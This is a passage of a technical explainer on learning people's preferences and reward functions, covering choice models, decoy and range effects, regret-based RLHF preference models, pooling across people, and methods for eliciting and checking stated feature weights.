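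Sometimes the weight depends on the person's circumstances. A renter who goes to the office five days a week may give every 10 minutes of commute a weight of −0.5, and only −0.2 after switching to two days. Fitting one weight to both periods gives a value in between, which is wrong for both. If the statistician instead multiplies the commute by the number of office days per week, a single weight of −0.1 for every 10 minutes fits both periods.

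In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) teach robots adjustments of this kind, which they call calibrated features. For example, a robot should keep its distance from a stove that is on, but distance doesn't matter when the stove is cold. The robot shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. It learns from the answers how heat changes that feature, then fits an ordinary reward over the calibrated features. In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, but the simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. In a study with 12 people, participants could answer the new kind of question.

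### When the other options matter

Under Luce's axiom, adding a duplicate of flat B cut flat A's predicted share from 45% to 29%. Transport economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. If half the buses are painted a different colour, the axiom predicts that fewer people will drive, although the new colour gives drivers no reason to switch.

To test for the problem, a statistician can fit the weights to choices from the full list and then to choices from shorter lists. If the axiom holds, the two sets of weights should differ only by chance. The usual fix is nested logit, which groups similar options and allows their errors to be correlated. A parameter sets how strongly. When it is 1, the errors are independent and flat A's share is 29%. At 0.5 the share is 37%, and it approaches 45% as the parameter approaches 0.

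The attraction effect is harder to model. If a decoy flat is offered alongside flats A and B, and it is identical to A but costs $100 more, the Bradley-Terry values give A 39%, B 47% and the decoy 14%. In the attraction effect, the decoy makes A look like a bargain, so A's share might instead rise from 45% to 50%. No random utility model, including nested logit, can produce that rise, because in these models a new option can't increase an existing option's share.

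In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) tested for the effect by changing which option the decoy resembled. One question offered a 40% chance of $25, a 30% chance of $33 and a 40% chance of $22. The last bet was the decoy, a worse version of the first. A second question kept the first two bets but made the decoy a worse version of the 30% chance of $33. In the 1991 experiment that supplied these bets, people switched to whichever bet resembled the decoy but was better in about 15% to 20% of such pairs of questions. Hao and Lewis found nearly the same pattern when they turned the bets into rescue plans after a natural disaster. The size of the effect varied across their other moral scenarios, partly because people ranked the levels of a feature differently.

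Familiarity with the options doesn't remove these effects. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, had online workers choose between jobs counting shapes on a screen, and in some rounds do the job they had chosen. The extra options still influenced choices after the workers had experience of the jobs, but they made workers less likely to choose the job that resembled the decoy, the reverse of the usual effect. A correction estimated in one setting could therefore make the estimated weights less accurate in another. Asking about pairs is safer, as is giving each flat a decoy equally often. If the data come from a real market, the statistician can add a term for "better than another flat on this list" when fitting the choices, then leave it out of the reward function.

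### Choices that go in circles

Offering options in pairs doesn't guarantee consistent choices either. For example, a renter might take the cheaper flat when the rents differ by $100 or more, and otherwise take the one with the shorter commute.

| Flat | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| P | $1,000 | 40 minutes |
| Q | $1,060 | 30 minutes |
| R | $1,120 | 20 minutes |

This renter prefers Q to P and R to Q, but P to R. No set of values can produce all three preferences. If the renter follows the rule 90% of the time and the statistician asks about each pair equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives all three flats the same value. If the statistician never asks the renter to choose between P and R, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that the renter will take R over P 99% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

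One circle in the answers is weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin for each pair would produce one a quarter of the time. The statistician needs repeated answers to estimate the log-odds for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of Q over P, R over Q and P over R add up to zero, but here they add up to 6.6. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported such circles in choices between gambles, but he had selected people whose answers in a first session suggested they were prone to them, so the result doesn't show how common circles are.

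The statistician can build the $100 threshold into the model and predict the choices well. The model still can't supply a reward function, since each of the three flats loses to another one, so someone has to decide what the software should do in that case. The statistician can also let people say that two options are incomparable, but Drago and colleagues show that the log-likelihood then cannot be concave. "Incomparable" should be likely when A is much cheaper but much less comfortable, and when A is much more expensive but much more comfortable, but not when the two options are equal in price and comfort. The log-likelihood of that answer therefore dips between the first two cases, and a fitting program can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest.

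### Answers that change between sessions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it. Bradley-Terry noise around constant weights could produce similar rates, and it also predicts more changes when the two patients score nearly the same, so the changes alone don't show that anyone's moral views shifted.

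Comparing how often repeated answers differ within a session and across sessions would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a renter's commute weight is −0.2 on relaxed days and −0.8 on stressful ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The renter is offered a flat that costs $500 more but saves 100 minutes of commuting, and takes it 5% of the time on relaxed days and 95% of the time on stressful days. Two answers to this offer differ 9% of the time when given on the same day and 50% of the time when given on unrelated days. If the weights were constant, these two rates would be equal.

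A hierarchical model can handle this by treating each session as a separate person whose weights vary around the renter's average. It can't determine whether the software should use the renter's average weights or today's. A statistician who asks every question in one session would not notice that the weights change between sessions, and would report a small standard error around that day's weights.

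### Judging behaviour over time

Most methods assume that when people compare stretches of behaviour, they judge each stretch by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge each stretch by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible.

Take software that searches for a flat. Each week of searching costs 1, signing a lease is worth 10, and the search takes three well-spent weeks. With no discounting, the best possible total is 7 at the start and 9 with one week to go. A person compares two clips, each two weeks long:

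| Clip | Summed reward | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful weeks | −2 | 7 | 9 | 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0 |
| Two wasted weeks | −2 | 7 | 7 | 7 − (−2 + 7) = 2 |

Someone who compares regret picks the useful weeks over the wasted ones 88% of the time, whereas someone who compares summed reward has no preference between them. If a statistician assumes summed reward when the person is using regret, the fitted reward for a useful week is 1 point higher than for a wasted one, although the true rewards are equal. The fitted weights then reflect both what the person wants and which weeks help them get it.

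Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid after learning the rewards in dollars. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model's advantage was real but small, since it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-best driving more often when there were few answers to learn from, though both models did well with plenty of answers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with the summed reward displayed above each clip. In one kind of comparison, most still preferred the clip with the lower sum because the other looked clumsy.

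Whether the mistake does any harm is disputed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the fit recovers the optimal advantage, which is each action's regret with the sign reversed. In the example, this is 0 for a useful week and −1 for a wasted one. Software that maximises the total advantage still behaves as well as possible, because the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. Estimation errors can change this. If arranging and cancelling viewings were estimated at +0.1 per round, the software could keep doing it forever. Knox and colleagues advise taking the highest-scoring action in each situation instead of maximising the total.

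Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for rewards attached to situations instead of actions. They prove that when people look ahead and the data compare single steps, the fit returns each situation's value, which includes the future reward expected to follow it. In their example, software cycles through an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth, say, 20. After the goal it must return to the ordinary state, where it waits about 100 steps for another chance. Going for the goal earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone +1, staying there looks about five times as good as moving on, so the software stays and loses 1 at every step.

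The two results differ because one learned reward scores actions and the other scores situations. A reward for actions can give the software extra reward for reaching a promising situation and subtract it when the software leaves, as in potential shaping. A reward for situations has no way to subtract it on leaving, so the software can collect the extra reward repeatedly.

Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that people know what the best behaviour is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so favours moves to the left. An algorithm that knows the real layout, and assumes the person does too, infers a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the person's own estimate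 of future reward to the summed reward, and learning that estimate separately from the reward. Their method recovers a suitable reward even if the person's beliefs are wrong or the person only compares sums. *SP3O* (2026) also seeks a compromise between summed reward and regret, with a model that includes future value but requires less knowledge of the environment than regret does.

People may not have a fixed way of comparing options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) moved participants towards either the regret model or the summed-reward model by showing them that quantity for each clip, or by training them to calculate it. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects. When participants were trained on one game and then judged clips from another, the training still worked for summed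 reward but not for regret, possibly because regret was tiring to work out. So a designer can choose the model first and then try to get people to answer in line with it, as long as the task isn't too demanding.

### Pooling different people

Fitting one set of weights to many people can hide what all of them want. Suppose half of a group of renters give a ground-floor flat a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. Each renter's choice can be predicted 88% of the time, but the pooled choices split evenly, so the fitted weight is 0, the same as if none of them cared about being on the ground floor.

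Pooling also shrinks weights when people agree on the direction. If one person's log-odds of choosing A are 0.5 and another's are 4, their probabilities of choosing A are 62% and 98%. The average probability is 80%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.4, whereas the average of the two log-odds is 2.25, which corresponds to 90%. The pooled estimate is lower because the fit averages probabilities, and a person already near 100% has little room to pull the average up.

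A mixture model is meant to recover the separate groups, but pairwise choices may not contain enough information if each person answers only once. Suppose half of the renters rank three flats A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone tosses a coin. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the renters' favourite in the second. Several answers from each person can help. In the ground-floor example, two answers from the same renter to the same question agree 79% of the time, compared with 50% if the renter tossed a coin.

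*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that the pooled Bradley-Terry ranking is equivalent to the Borda count when every pair is compared equally often and each flat has its own value. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how many rivals they beat on average. If 60% of renters rank the flats A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to B. But A beats an average of 1.2 rivals and B beats 1.4, so B comes first. If the statistician had left C out of the questions, A would have won.

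Linear rewards add a stranger failure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a pooled linear Bradley-Terry fit can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. A small case shows how. Every renter gives 10 square metres a weight of 0.8. For each kilometre closer to the city centre, 80% of renters have a weight of 2 and 20%, who want quiet, have −2. The statistician asks two questions:

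| Flat A compared with flat B | Share choosing A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km closer, same size | 73% | 0.99 |
| 2 km closer, 10 square metres larger | 80% | 1.39 |

The first row gives a weight of 0.99 per kilometre. Two kilometres should then produce log-odds of 1.97, but the observed figure is only 1.39 because the renters who want quiet still refuse. The fit accounts for the difference with a weight of −0.58 on size. Software using these weights would pick the smaller of two otherwise identical flats, against the wishes of every renter, even though each renter satisfies both assumptions.

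Adding a question about size alone would help here, but such questions don't always help. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the proof uses two almost identical options that everyone ranks the same way. A unanimous choice between flats that differ by a tenth of a square metre hardly affects the fit. The result covers a broad class of methods that minimise a loss, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a similar one doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues avoid it by adapting a voting rule, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model. Fitting each person separately also avoids the problem, but whoever combines the results then has to decide how to compare different people's scales.

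### Why weighted sums often predict well anyway

Linear models have often predicted well despite all this. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed cases in which even models with crude weights predicted better than human experts. In one, judges' predictions of the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Giving every standardised measurement the same weight produced a correlation of 0.60. Regression weights did slightly worse when tested on new students, at 0.57, because estimating them from a limited sample introduced errors that equal weights don't have.

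Dawes's argument requires someone to know which measurements matter and whether more of each is better or worse. Given that, the exact weights often make little difference. Suppose our original renter's weights of −1, −0.5 and 0.8 are replaced with −1, −1 and 1. If the features of flats are uncorrelated and vary equally in these units, the flats' values under the old and new weights have a correlation of 0.97. If the features also follow bell curves, the renter would choose the same flat under both sets of weights in 92% of random pairs.

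This strongly supports using linear models for prediction, but it is also a reason not to treat good predictions as evidence that the weights are correct. The crude weights imply that 10 minutes is worth $100, twice what the renter would pay. Dawes's defence also fails where people disagree about the sign of a weight, as the ground-floor renters do.

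## Asking people for their weights

Crude weights predict well when features are uncorrelated, but features are usually correlated among the flats on a sensible shortlist. Once the renter has crossed off every flat that is worse than another on every feature, the cheap flats that remain tend to be small or far away. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, cite a proof that this makes features negatively correlated, and conclude that the weights then matter. Suppose someone uses weights of −1 and −1 for rent and commute instead of the renter's −1 and −0.5. If the two features are normally distributed, with equal variance in these units and no correlation, both sets of weights pick the same flat in 90% of random pairs. With a correlation of −0.8, they agree in only 75%.

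An analyst who wants better weights without a long series of choices can ask the renter for them. Suppose the flats on offer differ as follows:

| Feature | Worst to best | Units of change | Value of the change to the renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,200 to $1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Commute | 70 to 10 minutes | 6 | 3 |
| Size | 40 to 60 square metres | 2 | 1.6 |

### From an importance to a weight

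Most procedures ask how important a feature is, which the analyst takes to mean the value of moving from its worst level to its best. The conversion to a weight per unit is therefore

weight = sign × importance / range in units

If the renter gives 30 points to rent, 45 to commute and 25 to size, the weights are −15, −7.5 and 12.5. The analyst has to know or ask which end of each range is better, because the points don't show whether a weight is positive or negative. Shi and Knox suggest defining features so that more is always better, or letting each weight run from −1 to 1.

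Importances are only relative, so the last step is to choose a convention for their overall size. Dividing by 15 sets the rent weight to −1, the commute weight to −0.5 and the size weight to 0.83, so a commute 10 minutes shorter is worth $50 and an extra 10 square metres is worth $83. The actual scale of the weights still has to be estimated from people's choices.

### Five ways to ask

The table lists the procedures in order of effort, with answers our renter might plausibly give. The true values are $50 and $80.

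| Procedure | Answers for rent, commute and size | Value of 10 minutes | Value of 10 square metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 9 | 8, 9, 7 | $38 | $88 |
| Ranking | Second, first, third | $50 | $50 |
| Dividing 100 points | 30, 45, 25 | $50 | $83 |
| Swing weighting | 67, 100, 53 | $50 | $79 |
| Trade-off questions | $100 for 20 minutes, $160 for 20 square metres | $50 | $80 |

Ratings are quick, but the renter can call everything important. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, compared ratings of camera features with a method that forced people to trade off features. The standard deviation of a person's importances, divided by their mean, was 0.40 with ratings and 0.85 with forced trade-offs. The 0.85 was probably a little too high, since shrinking the differences between importances slightly improved predictions. A rating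 scale that starts at 1 also gives some weight to features the person doesn't care about.

A ranking supplies only an order. Our renter's ranking shows that 60 minutes are worth more than $200 and 20 square metres less than $200, so 10 minutes are worth more than $33 and 10 square metres less than $100. Any more exact figure comes from the formula that turns ranks into weights:

| Formula | Rent, commute, size | Value of 10 minutes | Value of 10 square metres |
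|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum: 3, 2 and 1 points | 33%, 50%, 17% | $50 | $50 |
| Rank reciprocal: 1, 1/2 and 1/3 | 27%, 55%, 18% | $67 | $67 |
| Average of all weights with this order | 28%, 61%, 11% | $73 | $40 |

John and Edwards describe the first two formulas and find little theoretical or empirical reason to prefer any one conversion. The third formula is the basis of SMARTER, one of two methods Edwards and Barron (1994) present in *SMARTS and SMARTER*.

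Dividing 100 points forces a trade-off, because each point given to rent is a point less for something else. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used this format alongside ratings from 1 to 9, asking people to report the weights they had just used to choose between imaginary homes. Netzer and Srinivasan warn that even a diligent person struggles to divide points among ten or more features. John and Edwards suspect that people dividing points may think about differences, although the conversion uses ratios, but they knew of no test of this. For example, the difference between 45 and 30 points is the same as between 30 and 15, but the ratios are 1.5 and 2.

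Swing weighting, the basis of Edwards and Barron's SMARTS, asks people how much they value moving each feature from its worst level to its best. Monat (2009) sets out the steps in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The renter imagines a flat with the highest rent ($1,200), the longest commute (70 minutes) and the smallest area (40 square metres), and says which feature they would move to its best level first. They choose the commute, which gets 100 points. They choose rent second and say that cutting it by $200 is worth two-thirds as much as cutting the commute by an hour, so rent gets 67.

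In a trade-off question, a method Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, a person gives the point at which they are indifferent between two options. Suppose a flat costs $1,000 and is 40 minutes from work, and a renter says an otherwise identical flat 20 minutes from work would be just as good at $1,100. The two flats then have equal value, so w₁ − 2w₂ = 0 and the commute weight is half the rent weight. Two such questions are enough for three features, and the answers give weights per unit directly. But *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) describes indifference questions as sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic.

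### Why importance needs a range

Without size, if the rent range is $200 and the commute range is 60 minutes, changes across the full ranges are worth 2 and 3 to the renter, so the importances are 40% for rent and 60% for commute. If a longer list widens the rent range to $1,000, the changes are worth 10 and 3, and the importances become 77% and 23%, even though the renter's weights are still −1 and −0.5.

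An analyst who reused the old 40% and 60% with the new ranges would conclude that 10 minutes are worth $250, five times the true figure. The analyst can correct this by multiplying each attribute's importance by its new range divided by its old one. Rent goes from 40 to 200 while commute stays at 60, which again gives 77% and 23% of the total. This correction assumes that each extra $100 matters equally across the whole range, and it requires knowing which range the renter had in mind.

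The question "How important is rent to you?" doesn't specify a range of rents. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job-seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who wouldn't take a worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. Even so, Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts assess weights from importance alone.

### Do people adjust when the range changes?

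If people took the range into account, the analyst could simply show them the list of flats before asking for weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people do this by having students weight features of flats and of sites for gas plants, then weight them again after the range of one feature had changed (for the flats, the number of break-ins). Of 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. But the required changes were small, and the errors altered the best option in only three cases.

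A second experiment simplified the problem. The researchers told students that a car's fuel economy, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, was twice as important as its weight in pounds. They then doubled all the fuel economy figures, so the importance ratio should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students asked whether the importance numbers should change, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. Another 35 read instructions saying that the numbers should change, and only seven moved them in the right direction.

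Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights too little. Their index of adjustment is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. According to Monat, the index averaged 0.34 both in their study and in a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three procedures, for which Monat gives these figures:

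| Procedure | Range sensitivity (1 is full adjustment) |
|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that the more a question makes people compare changes in different features, the more they take the range into account. In a later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found that swing and trade-off weights responded to the range more than direct ratios did.

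No procedure reached 1, which is especially troubling for trade-off questions. Someone who always valued 10 minutes at $50 would score 1, so a lower score means the price people put on their time changes with the options offered. Fischer also found that trade-off questions gave the most important feature more weight than the other two procedures did, so they may have a bias of their own.

People may adjust weakly because they already have a range in mind from experience. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, in five of which people ignored the range. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, with which nobody had experience. Monat therefore proposes using the range people already have in mind. The analyst asks which rent would be excellent and which would be terrible, and keeps those two points whatever flats are on offer. If our renter says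 $800 and $1,800 for rent, and 10 and 70 minutes for the commute, the importance of rent is 77% and that of the commute is 23% for every list of flats.

Monat tried this with 42 people and three cars priced within $200 of each other. Under swing weighting, six people's weights favoured a car that was $100 cheaper than another but no better on anything else, whereas nobody's did with the fixed ranges. But Monat designed the test to expose the weakness of narrow ranges, and $100 may have been worth more to some buyers than Monat assumed. The method also works only if people think of those same two extremes when they rate importance, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive" range were no better than others.

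### The numbers people like to use

Even when the range is settled, a person's numerical weights may show little more than how they rank the features. Pöyhönen compared five procedures and found that they gave different weights, mainly because people moved in even steps from whatever number the procedure started with. In SMART, an older method, the least important feature gets 10 points and people score the others in proportion to it. Someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Under swing weighting, which starts from 100 for the most important feature, they might give the same four features 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top feature then has 50% of the total under SMART and 29% under swing weighting, although the order is identical.

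Asking people to compare features in words can also produce the wrong weights. The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that compares features in pairs, converts phrases into ratios. If our renter calls the 60-minute change "slightly more important" than the $200 change, the usual scale converts this to a ratio of 3, which makes 10 minutes worth $100. An alternative scale that Pöyhönen tested converts the same phrase to 1.5, which gives the correct $50. Participants used the phrases about equally often under both scales, so they apparently weren't thinking about the numbers the phrases stood for.

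Dividing a feature into parts can also change the weights. With only rent and commute, the rank-sum formula gives commute 67%, when the correct figure is 60%. If the analyst splits the commute into 30 minutes of walking and 30 on the train, each part has a correct weight of 30%, so rent, at 40%, moves to the top of the ranking. The formula then gives the two parts a combined weight of 50%. Pöyhönen found that splitting could raise or lower an individual's weights, and suggested that analysts show people the results as they go and ask them to resolve inconsistencies.

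### Self-explicated methods

Market researchers have built these questions into a standard procedure called the self-explicated method. Netzer and Srinivasan describe two stages. The person first rates how desirable each level of a feature is, and the analyst rescales the ratings so that the worst level gets 0 and the best gets 10. The person then rates how valuable it would be to go from the worst level to the best, and the analyst rescales these importances to add up to 100. The value of a level is

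importance × desirability / 10

Suppose size has an importance of 25, and the renter rates the desirability of 40, 50 and 60 square metres at 0, 8 and 10. Those sizes are then worth 0, 20 and 25 points, so the first 10 square metres add 20 points and the next 10 add only 5. The analyst can get a single weight by dividing the 25 points by the two 10-square-metre steps, but this treats both steps as equal and loses the levelling-off. The ratings also show that the weight is positive, because the renter prefers more space.

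The traditional version gives no standard errors. Netzer and Srinivasan's adaptive version does, and it replaces the importance ratings with easier questions. The person ranks the features, then divides 100 points between two at a time. If our renter splits them 60:40 between commute and rent, the ratio is 1.5. The logarithm of each ratio is the difference between the logs of the two importances, so ordinary regression can estimate the importances from several such answers. Extra pairs help check whether the answers are consistent. If the commute-to-rent ratio is 1.5 and the rent-to-size ratio is 1.25, the commute-to-size ratio should be about 1.9, or a split of about 65:35.

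With 12 features there are 66 possible pairs, so the program asks only about some of them. It starts with the features ranked first, middle and last, and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them. It then looks for the gap where those lines could be most wrong, which it measures as

(upper importance − lower importance) × number of features in between / 2

For one participant choosing cameras, resolution had an importance of 21.4, battery life 8.5 and video 0.7. Four features lay between resolution and battery life, and five between battery life and video, so the possible errors were about 26 and 19. The program next asked about price, the feature in the middle of the first gap, because the possible error was larger there. It stops when the remaining gaps are small compared with their standard errors, or after a set number of questions.

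Participants answered about 18 of these questions on average, but five to seven would have predicted their choices about as well. The adaptive version identified the favourite of four cameras 61% of the time, compared with 45% for the traditional one. About half of the improvement over the competing methods came from the ranking stage. This suggests that asking people for a ranking, with even one numerical comparison to set the spread, is a good use of their time.

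### Stated weights as a prior

An analyst who has both statements and choices can use the statements as a prior. The ridge penalty can pull the weights towards the stated weights instead of towards zero, and the analyst then maximises

log-likelihood − (λ/2) × Σ (weight − stated weight)²

The renter's four error-free answers about rent and commute show the effect. With λ = 1 and a pull towards zero, the fit implied that the renter liked commuting. If the renter has stated weights of −1 for rent and −0.5 for commute, and the pull is towards those instead, the same λ gives −1.39 and −0.18. The signs are right, but 10 minutes of commuting are worth only $13. Raising λ to 10 gives −1.07 and −0.43, which makes 10 minutes worth $40.

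The result depends on λ, which should reflect how far people's stated weights usually are from the weights they use when choosing. An analyst with data from many people can estimate this distance with a hierarchical model. The example also assumes a scale of 1. Statements give only the relative sizes of the weights, so in general the prior should be centred on the stated weights multiplied by an unknown scale, which the analyst estimates from the choices.

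Combining the two sources doesn't always help. Adaptive conjoint analysis, a widely used commercial method, starts with self-explicated ratings and adds comparisons between partly described products. In Netzer and Srinivasan's camera study, adding 21 such comparisons did not improve on the ratings alone. Adaptive conjoint analysis predicted correctly 40% of the time and a newer variant 44%, compared with 45% for the ratings, but these differences could be due to chance. Netzer and Srinivasan describe the evidence from other studies as mixed.

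Statements are more useful where choices contain no information. In the market where every extra $100 of rent bought exactly 5 square metres, even unlimited choices revealed only that twice the rent weight plus the size weight came to −1.2. If the renter adds that 10 square metres are worth $80, the size weight must be −0.8 times the rent weight, which gives −1 for rent and 0.8 for size. But if the renter mistakenly says $50, the weights come out as −0.8 and 0.4, and further choices in that market would never expose the mistake.

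## How people's stated weights compare with the weights in their choices

Stated weights can fill gaps in the choice data only if they are close to the weights people use when they choose. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1960s. In these studies, a person makes a series of choices or judgements, a researcher infers weights from them, and the person then reports how much each feature counted.

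### The sceptical case and the replies

*Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971), by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reviewed the early studies and found that stated and inferred weights matched only partly. People tended to overstate the importance of minor features and understate how much they relied on one or two major ones. For example, a renter whose choices depended 70% on rent, 25% on commute and 5% on size might report weights of 45%, 30% and 25%.

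In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgements. They argued that people instead explain their judgements with theories about what ought to matter, and that these explanations are accurate only when the theories happen to be right. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

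The stocking study is weaker evidence about features that people compare deliberately. A renter could be unaware of favouring the flat at the top of the page and still know that $100 of rent matters twice as much to them as 10 minutes of travel.

One reply to the sceptics is that people may know their weights but struggle to put numbers on them. In *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that people could pick out their own weights from among other people's better than they could state them. This fits the evidence that the same person gives different weights under different procedures. The finding also supports methods that show people what a model has inferred and let them correct it, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did.

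Another objection is that the early studies assumed everyone used a weighted sum. If someone used a shortcut instead, such as simply picking the cheaper flat, a truthful report could look wrong because the researcher had fitted the wrong rule.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) answered this objection in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* by fitting six choice rules to each person's choices. One rule was the weighted sum, and the other five came from three shortcuts, alone or combined: using a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that counts, and noticing only which option is better on a feature.

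The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine features. The options were imaginary homes in two studies and real films in the third, where participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to report it.

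Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones they had used and named the most important one. They also reported which direction they preferred on each feature and which shortcuts they had taken. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine inferred ones for each person.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
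|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for the three highest-weighted features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average gap between stated and inferred weights, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Share who reported the right choice rule (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

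Only 40% of participants used the weighted sum. In the studies of homes, about half used a single feature, and someone who chooses only by size can get a correlation of 1 just by naming size. But removing the people who used a single feature lowered the averages only slightly. The lower figure for films may be partly due to the features, which included the quality of the plot and of the dialogue. If real films with better plots also tend to have better dialogue, it is harder to infer the weight on each from people's choices.

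Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average guess for the correlation was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher. Senior academics were the furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. The experts were right about choice rules, predicting that 36% of participants would report theirs correctly.

Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither reasoning ability nor questionnaires about self-insight reliably predicted whose reports would be accurate, so a designer can't identify accurate reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

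A high correlation can also hide a serious mistake about a trade-off. If our renter, with weights of −1, −0.5 and 0.8, reported −0.5, −1 and 0.8, the correlation would still be 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the renter knowing that rent and travel are bad and space is good. But the reported weights imply that 10 minutes are worth $200, four times the true figure. The average gap between weights is more informative here. An error of 0.13 in a weight of 0.5 shifts the price the person seems to put on that feature by about a quarter.

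### Why other studies find less agreement

Cash and Oppenheimer found much lower correlations with their Knowledge of Weights method. Participants made 14 choices, each between three options with six features, and then divided 100% among the features according to how much each had counted. The options were homes, jobs, romantic partners, colleges or songs. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports another set of studies that used the same approach for choices between high schools with seven or eight features.

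The researchers simulated people with perfect self-knowledge to find out how high the correlation between stated and inferred weights could be. For each participant, a computer made choices using exactly the weights the participant had stated, and the usual software then inferred weights from those choices.

| Options | Correlation for real participants | Correlation with perfect self-knowledge |
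|---|---|---|
| Homes, jobs, partners and colleges | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| High schools | 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore not produce a correlation near 1. Participants reached about four-fifths of the maximum in the first group of studies and about two-thirds in the school studies. In the first group, the shortfall was statistically clear only for homes. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the maximum is also somewhat too high. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude from the school studies that participants didn't know how much weight they had placed on each feature. There was a real shortfall, but the results don't justify a conclusion that strong. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a general sample.

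Cash and Oppenheimer's study differs most from the one by Morris and colleagues in what the correlation compares. Morris and colleagues compared features within each person, so a participant did well by knowing which features mattered more to them. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one feature at a time, so participants did well as a group only if those who said they cared more about a feature also gave it more weight in their choices.

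Suppose the choices of two renters imply these percentages, and each renter happens to state the other's:
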